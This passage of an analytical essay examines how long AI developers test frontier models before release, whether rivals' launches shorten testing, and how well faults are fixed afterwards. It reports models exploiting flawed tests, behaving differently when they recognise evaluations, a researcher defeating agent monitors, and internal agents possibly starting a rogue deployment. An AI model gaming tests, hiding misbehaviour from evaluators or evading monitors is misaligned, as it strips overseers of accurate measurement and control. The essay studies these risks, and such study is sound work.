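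An upgrade can weaken a safeguard that worked in earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability over GPT-6 Astra. But with the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the new model refused only 2.1% of requests in one misuse test, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. With all the safeguards meant for the public switched on, GPT-6.2 Astra also refused every request, so ordinary users would have been blocked. The model's own refusals still matter because they are the backup if someone gets past the classifiers.

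Automation makes the calendar a poor guide to how much testing took place. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 500. A tester who checks 200 tasks has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − (1 − 1/500)^200 ≈ 0.33

With 1,000 tasks the chance is 86%. The extra tasks might take a person weeks, but computers can run them in parallel. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly have appeared in a sample that size, though a person or monitoring program would still have had to recognise it as a fault.

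On the other hand, models can now do much longer tasks, which are harder to test. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Less than a year later, METR's most conservative estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours. Tests that were once hard enough to show a model's limits become too easy, and evaluators need time to write harder ones. Three weeks of testing in 2026 may therefore cover less of what a model can do than three weeks did in 2025.

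### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the day it released each model, but developers have not always done so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its shorter equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the separate Pro version of the model.

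A developer that publishes no card may still have tested its model and kept the results private. But the missing card makes it even harder for customers to compare how carefully that developer and its rivals test.

Even a system card published on time may need correcting. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card six days after launch, partly to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September, 19 days after launch, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. The health error is little evidence about catastrophic risk, but a second run of the test might have caught it before release.

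### What evaluators can do in a week and in a month

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks to test a model can often find only obvious weaknesses. They use public benchmarks, standard prompts and familiar methods of attack, which are enough for a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually lack time to tailor their tests to the model or to fix and rerun them, so they may underestimate its abilities.

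SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday 26 October and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. OpenAI responded to its report of missing refusals with an updated version, which refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. SecureBio received the configurations meant for launch on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

In this case, existing tests found a serious weakness within a few days. In the remaining two weeks, OpenAI made a repair and SecureBio checked it. The useful part of a testing window may therefore be the time left after the first findings. For GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before release. If those results had been alarming, OpenAI would have had to repair and retest the model in less than a week or delay the release.

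The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, substantially new systems often need that long too. Few of the testing periods in the table are that long. METR had four weeks of access to GPT-5, or 20 business days, while SecureBio had 15 business days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. Charnock and colleagues list longer periods as possible, but they knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

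They also warn that a developer may keep changing a model during those four weeks, so an evaluator who starts early may finish with detailed results about a version that nobody will use. An evaluator who starts late tests the final version but has too little time. Testing an early snapshot first and then the final version in a shorter second round would reduce both problems, and SecureBio's schedule came close to that.

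Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers need fewer runs to estimate how often it will give a dangerous one. But Charnock and colleagues argue that access and time are not full substitutes for each other, because evaluators need more days to use the extra access.

The 20-day benchmark is based on professional judgment. Charnock and colleagues don't report how many faults long tests find that short ones miss. An evaluator could measure this by recording the day of each finding and continuing to test the same version after its release. If most serious findings came in the first week, a longer window would mainly allow more time for repairs.

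### Cases in which evaluators ran out of time

The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.6, which launched without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, an independent tester, because the testing window was too short. Apollo received a first snapshot of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Chen records from the system card that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed to develop new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time. Whether a rival's plans influenced the release date is a separate question.

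In other cases evaluators finished their work but warned about the schedule. METR said it had tested o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks" and done most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. Anthropic acknowledged that outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 had worked at "fairly short notice" and with a "very rapid turnaround". These remarks show that the evaluators would have liked more time, but it is unclear what they would have found with it.

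Sometimes a suitable test is ready only after a model has been released. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reported results from AISI's hardest hacking exercise so far on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Both models solved the exercise, which uses a realistic company network with no deliberately built-in way to break in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions would have been less capable. AISI may also have had some results earlier and told OpenAI privately. But a test this difficult takes a long time to design, so evaluators need to start before a developer sends them the model.

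A fault in a safeguard can also last longer than any plausible period of testing before release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers. An extra month of testing before one launch might have exposed the gap, but so might a routine check at any point in those eleven months.

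### Where more days would not help

METR had unusually good access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR (2026) still could not produce a measurement it trusted, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test to get the answers instead of solving the task.

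| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this largely on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, so its conclusion depended less on its own experiment than a reader might expect.

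With more time, METR could have repaired the flawed tasks and run them again, which might have helped a little. Charnock and colleagues think short testing windows rule out this kind of work. But METR also identified a problem that more ordinary testing would not solve. The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because a company that catches clumsy cheating would probably also catch a systematic attempt to gain power. If a later model misbehaved much less, it could be better aligned, or it could have learned to avoid detection. Determining which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

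Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test, and it recognises half its tests. Evaluators will find misbehaviour in about 1% of tests. Running the same tests for another month would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about half the true rate.

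AI models appear increasingly likely to treat a situation as a test and change their behavior as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, collects figures from Anthropic's audits of how its models behave in simulated situations. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and an AI judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behavior. The judge gave a high score to 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

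These percentages don't show how much worse the models would behave outside a test. A model that notices it is being tested might merely mention it, become more careful, or try to please the judge. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect. The company could try to measure it, for instance by suppressing the model's recognition of the test and seeing how its behaviour changes.

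METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low, raise different doubts. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought it likely that the risk from misalignment was low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

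That review was fairly light and relied on a single internal document, so it cannot establish how good Anthropic's testing is. But its criticism is about what the tests can show, and delaying the launch would not have addressed that.

A later release date would also not settle what counts as too dangerous. In November, METR drew on extensive private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One sign Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's best estimate of the speed-up was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because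 the estimate is so close to a doubling, Anthropic and METR could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's conclusion and says its decisions about thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". In one biological trial, no plan that people produced with Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this fell short of the higher danger threshold, but asks which score would have reached it. Until someone sets that score, a launch deadline could influence the decision.

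Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are discussing audits of AI developers before the science can support them. A fixed testing window could do harm if people took its completion as proof of safety. But evaluators are unlikely to develop better methods if they spend every window rushing through the old ones.

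### Risk before the release date

As the Hugging Face incident showed, a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models helped the company's engineers with large software projects before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than the company's best available model. Evaluators who wait until a model is being considered for release may miss such a system.

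For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

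One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so the same attempt would have been much harder for an AI model that reasons in writing. An evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model could not have discovered this weakness, however long the testing lasted. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for evaluating misalignment than checks on one model at its launch.

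These assessments depend on the companies' goodwill. Any of the four could have withdrawn from the pilot without METR telling the public, and all could remove private information. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to preserve good relations. It could not solidly defend these claims, and they mattered little to its conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR did not change any conclusions as a result.

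Developers themselves have begun to test earlier. Besides the alignment tests that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an initial period of restricted use and paused work that did not meet the new rules. A race could also pressure developers to rush these checks, because a developer whose researchers get a better model sooner may build the next one faster. A guarantee of 20 business days before public release would not address this pressure unless the period started before the developer's own staff began using the model.

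## Whether rivals' launches set AI release dates

Critics of the AI race often combine three separate claims: developers time their releases in response to rivals, this makes the releases earlier, and testing gets shorter as a result. Each claim can be true without the next. For example, a developer that moves a launch from Thursday to Tuesday to get ahead of a rival loses almost no testing time. One that launches a month early may have saved the time by dropping a feature or moving engineers from another project, rather than by testing less.

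Fairly good evidence shows that developers respond to rivals. In one credibly reported case, a developer moved a release date forward by up to three weeks. In a well-documented case involving a different launch, the launch date left less time for safety tests. No public case clearly shows that a rival caused a developer to cut its tests.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer event. The research organization Epoch AI dates an updated version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 14 May. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, which the company had promised under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before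 those tests began, and the testers completed them in a single week despite complaints from employees.

OpenAI agreed that the tests had taken a week but defended them. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. To prepare for the short schedule, the team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, so that everyone could start as soon as the model arrived. Outside experts had been working on earlier snapshots of the model for longer.

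In April the team and OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore have changed which version came out in May, but not necessarily the date. This is a sensible precaution if a week is long enough to find the problem, but the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

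The case is good evidence that a launch date can compress testing, since an OpenAI tester said so. It is much weaker evidence that rivals determine the date. None of the people in the article blamed Google, and none said that OpenAI had moved the launch date. The one-day gap does suggest that OpenAI wanted to get attention before Google did, but Google announces its event well in advance, so OpenAI could have planned around it for months. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, but a company without competitors can also set a date that is too early.

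### GPT-5.2, December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's models on many tests. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" on 1 December. In a memo, he delayed advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. He also promised a new model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

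Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes Tom Warren of The Verge, who had heard that OpenAI originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI released the model on December 11, at most 20 days earlier than originally planned.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had set the release date. She said it had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and customers such as Shopify and Zoom had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had a working model before the code red. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, later also played down the alarm,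 saying that the company had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*).

Most of this is compatible with Warren's report. A model can take months to build, be ready by early December and still come out two weeks sooner because of Google. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* quotes a passage in which Warren also wrote that GPT-5.2 was ready. Only Simo's remark about the particular week directly contradicts Warren. Warren's version seems more likely, because Altman's memo had presented the new model as part of the response to Google. OpenAI has not published the schedule that would settle the question.

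The evidence that OpenAI cut safety testing is much weaker. According to Garner's *When Speed Beats Perfection* (2025), some employees reportedly thought GPT-5.2 needed more time, and OpenAI overruled them. This account is second-hand, and the employees may have wanted the time to improve the model's answers rather than test for dangers. Early customers' opinions don't settle the matter either, because they were judging how useful the model was. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. The company could also have saved time in other ways. According to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Altman told teams to pause work on the Sora video app, which may have freed people to finish GPT-5.2 sooner.

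A developer can also launch soon after a rival but delay part of the release. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic released its latest model. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got it immediately, while companies that wanted to build it into their own software had to wait for OpenAI to add protections against hacking. This let OpenAI compete with Anthropic's launch, but some of the safety work continued while many people already had the model.

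### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the University of Oxford's *MondAI Roundup* (2026). Both companies presented their models as useful for far more than programming, so they were competing for the same customers and press coverage.

At least one of the companies very likely knew about the other's plans. But if either company moved its announcement forward by a few minutes to be first, that cannot have reduced testing. Both models were finished by that morning, and companies do not run tests such as biology trials in the last fifteen minutes before a launch.

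Whether the race affected testing depends on when Anthropic and OpenAI each settled on 5 February and what date each had in mind before. If Anthropic chose the date to match OpenAI's, the race may be why Opus 4.6 went without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. If Anthropic had planned the date since the autumn, poor planning explains Apollo's short window. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

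GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed OpenAI had failed to put required safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case. Haste might explain the missing safeguards, but so might a genuine disagreement about what the framework required, which more testing would not have resolved.

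### How long a developer stays ahead

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Between the release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top-scoring model changed 11 times, or about once every 49 days. In six of those changes OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed from one company to another only five times.

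| Company in the lead | Period | Days | Model that overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 200 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Google | 31 March to 16 April 2025 | 16 | o3 |
| OpenAI | 16 April to 18 November 2025 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 23 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 180 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 to at least 13 August 2026 | At least 65 | None in Epoch AI's data |

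Google's two leads lasted only 16 and 23 days, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI hurried to win back first place. OpenAI was already producing a new best model roughly every eight weeks, so a rival that overtook it at a random point in that cycle should expect to stay ahead for about four weeks, even if OpenAI did not react. Google's leads were not much shorter than that.

A better check is the time between OpenAI's own record-setting models. OpenAI took 65 days to go from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, with Gemini 3 released in between. The gaps before and after, when no rival had taken the lead, were 61 and 56 days. These dates show no sign that Gemini 3 sped OpenAI up. They don't refute Warren's report, because the gap might have been 80 days without Google. Release dates reveal little about this unless the planned dates are also known.

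The leads are also small. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, and Epoch AI's margin of error for most models is several points, so a slightly different set of benchmarks could change the order. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. A developer that spends six more weeks on testing could therefore easily lose first place in the index, though many customers would struggle to notice the difference.

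### Why close launch dates prove little

Epoch AI's list includes 26 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI between 1 January and 13 August 2026, counting models that a company released on the same day as one launch. Some of the launches were of small models. Twenty of the 26 (77%) came within a week of a launch by another of the five companies.

Launches were so frequent, however, that random dates would have produced nearly the same result. OpenAI's rivals had 20 launches in those 225 days. Any given rival launch has a 15 in 225 chance of falling on the same day as a random OpenAI launch or within seven days either side of it. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

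1 − (1 − 15/225)^20 ≈ 0.75

The figure is about the same for the five companies together. Most launches in 2026 therefore came in the same week as a rival's, so close timing alone does not show that one company was reacting to another.

The evidence that rivals affect launch dates is slightly stronger, though still weak, over shorter gaps. Eleven of the 26 launches came within a day of a rival's. Because all 26 fell between Tuesday and Friday, about eight would be expected to do so by chance. Companies might be moving their dates by a day or two to share or steal attention, but the extra three could also be luck. Even if companies do this, such a small shift would have little effect on testing.

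Release dates that look random could still be influenced by rivals' launches, because counting launches can detect only reactions that bring dates together. If one company brings a launch forward to match a rival and another delays one to avoid being overshadowed, the two reactions could cancel out in the totals. A developer that released three weeks before a rival because it feared being second would create no cluster, even though it might have lost three weeks of testing.

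### When developers waited

Competition does not always decide when developers release AI models. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work even though rivals were close behind.

| Decision | What had to wait | For how long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Hacking ability and weak containment |
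| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI dropped it | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Only the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a planned release. The other two delayed training, which may or may not delay a release months later.

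In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped this training on models meant for release while it attacked and strengthened its own research environments. It had found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and the Hugging Face break-in had just shown what its models could do during a test. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development for safety reasons. The new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for some of the training.

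These were real drawbacks, and OpenAI accepted them while competitors carried on. Meta, xAI and Google all released new models in the first half of August. But OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the pause and launched GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on 11 September, describes that launch only 24 days after the company announced the pause. OpenAI had also just been very publicly embarrassed. It denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but a company under that much scrutiny might well be more cautious than usual.

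The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence that test results can stop a release despite competition. As far as outsiders know, no accident forced OpenAI to drop it. Customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2. But the decision hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier and still had a new model to sell. Acting on a bad test result would be harder if OpenAI needed the model to catch up with rivals.

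Anthropic's delay came before there was a model to test. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, and that the delay did not affect models already on sale.

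Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If that pace applies to the delay, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in 12 weeks a year earlier. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and one day's rise can have many causes.

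Some readers doubted that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was much of a sacrifice. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company gave up without knowing what it had planned to train in those weeks.

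Even a genuine training delay does not lengthen the testing of the finished model, and it could shorten it. If Anthropic starts training six weeks late but still wants to release at the same time as its rivals, it has to make up the time somewhere, and testing comes near the end. If it also delays the release, testers lose no time and may have fewer faults to find because the alignment work came first. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches, and the dates of those pauses would be better evidence about testing than the training delay. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves later models. That would give testers some time before one risky kind of internal use, regardless of what rivals release.

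Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think longer waits may be necessary. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies for good, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

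These sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues. But if they are right about the gap, neither company is releasing its strongest model as soon as it works, which doesn't fit the simplest account of a race. The companies may be acting out of caution, but they may also want to use unreleased models to speed up their own research or keep rivals from studying them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

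### Delays that have nothing to do with safety

Developers also wait because a model is not good enough or because they lack the computers to run it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google had a chatbot that it had not released. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that it "still had a lot of issues" and was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google, according to Goldman. ChatGPT's launch led Google to declare its own code red. Google later showed some users AI search summaries that recommended eating glue and rocks. This suggests that Google was in a hurry, though it might have missed the fault on a slower schedule too.

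A shortage of computers can also limit a launch. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. To outsiders, such a limit can look much like a release staged out of caution.

Long gaps between models are just as ambiguous, because a model may have failed its safety tests, performed worse than its rivals or needed chips the company did not have. Epoch AI's list contains nothing from Meta between Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026. It contains three new Flash models from Google between May and August 2026, but no new Pro model after February. Delays over performance are consistent with a race, because a weak model attracts few customers however early it comes out. They do not show that a developer would wait as long for a safety test, which might make no difference that customers notice.

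### Data that would identify the cause

The most useful records would be of developers' plans. For each model, a developer would note the intended release date three months, two months and one month ahead, along with how long it expected each test to take. Researchers could then compare the plan with what happened when a rival made an unexpected move. A launch that was widely known about in advance would be less useful, because the developer could have allowed for it from the start. Google's May 2024 event, which was public knowledge, would therefore be less useful than the launch of Gemini 3, whose strength seems to have surprised OpenAI.

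Suppose a developer plans 28 days of testing for each of 12 models. For six of them, no rival does anything surprising, and testers get 26 days on average. For the other six, a rival launches a strong model during the last month, and testers get an average of 19 days. If the two groups of models were about equally hard to test, the seven-day difference would be a fair estimate of how much testing time the rivals' launches took away. The records would also have to show which tests the developer dropped and which it only ran faster. If release dates moved by a week but testers still got 26 days, the launches would have changed the dates without shortening testing.

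Unexpected delays could also help show whether rivals' launches set release dates. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors had one less launch to worry about in October. OpenAI made that decision because of its own test results, so it was unrelated to how difficult Anthropic's or Google's next model was to test. If those companies then pushed their dates back and gave evaluators longer than planned, that would be good evidence that rivalry had been shortening their tests. If they changed nothing, that would suggest their schedules depended on something else. Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio already publish some of their access dates, but the planned release dates are in the developers' internal records.

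## Whether mistakes can be corrected after release

Short safety tests would matter less if developers could fix a model soon after its release, and people who favour early release count on this. Quick fixes can work when users notice and report a fault. They work much less well when an attacker secretly gets help from a model, or when the developer can no longer update every copy.

### OpenAI's argument for learning from use

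OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with the company's treatment of GPT-2, an early language model, which it first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI now thinks such caution would make sense if AI suddenly leapt from solving toy problems to transforming the world, because developers could then prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. If AI improves step by step, the company argues, developers prepare best for the next model by gaining experience with the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

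The argument for correcting mistakes after release is strongest for faults that nobody has thought to look for. Another month of the same tests would not find them, but a few days of ordinary use might.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a developer needs that much evidence to hold a model back, short tests make release more likely because they leave less time to find it. But OpenAI also says that some future models may be too risky for general use, and that it might limit those to trusted users or controlled settings. Iterative deployment can therefore mean a slow, staged release as well as a quick public launch.

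### Why cheap repairs lead to earlier releases

Software companies were releasing unfinished products and patching them long before chatbots existed. Arora, Caulkins and Telang explain this with an economic model in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A patch costs about the same to write whether ten people install it or ten million, so a company with many customers can afford to repair more. These repairs reduce the damage from bugs left in at launch, so the company has less reason to delay the release.

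Suppose a bug costs each customer $2 if it is permanent, or 50 cents if the company patches it quickly. The patch costs $100,000 to write. Another month of testing would remove the bug before launch, but the delay would cost each customer $1. The company cares about customers' losses because customers pay less for a product that is late or faulty.

| Cost per customer | 10,000 customers | 1 million customers |
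|---|---|---|
| Test for another month | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Release now and never patch | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Release now and patch | $10.50 | $0.60 |

The smaller company should keep testing, while the larger one should release now and patch later. A carmaker with a million customers would not get the same saving, because it would have to pay to repair each car.

In Arora and colleagues' model, a company without rivals releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. An earlier version of the paper (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) includes a competitor, and the company whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and receive better repairs. Some of the hurry that rivals cause may therefore benefit customers, whereas in Qi's model of AI releases such hurry mostly harms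 the public.

If the bug also did $5 of damage to other people for every customer before the patch arrived, the larger company would still save money by releasing now, but society would be better off if the company kept testing.

Most people use frontier models that run on the developer's computers, which makes the models easier to repair. *Patching the Cloud* extends the economic argument to software that a company runs for its customers. Such a company bears more of the cost of defects than one that sells copies, yet its most profitable choice is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller share of them. A developer that can repair a model at any time may therefore still not find every repair worthwhile.

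### Whether rivals speed up repairs

Competition may at least make companies repair faults sooner. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, studied security flaws that affected several companies' products. Companies released a patch about 52 days sooner on average when they competed with another affected company for the same customers. The threat of disclosure brought the patch forward by about 24 more days, since one company's patch can reveal the flaw to attackers who could then target the others. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), also found that companies patched faster when they shared a flaw, even with companies in other markets. A jailbreak that works on several developers' models could create similar pressure.

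Web browsers are a less encouraging case. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, examined 586 browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016 and found that companies generally patched faster when the market was more concentrated. The benefit shrank when one company became too dominant. Jo's explanation starts from a model in which n similar companies give their software away and compete only on security. Each chooses a level of security

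s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user, and φ reflects the cost of security. A monopolist spends nothing, because better security would bring it no new users. Security is highest with two companies and falls as more join, since each has fewer users to win by improving. With five companies, each provides 20% less security than it would with two. Loyal users also weaken the incentive. If half of them would never switch, security falls by about 29%.

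AI developers also compete on price and ability, so these percentages do not apply to them. Together, the studies suggest that having a rival can speed up repairs but that more rivals do not always help. They measure only how fast companies repaired known flaws, and a rival could lead a company to release a worse product and then patch it faster.

### How much a news correction repairs

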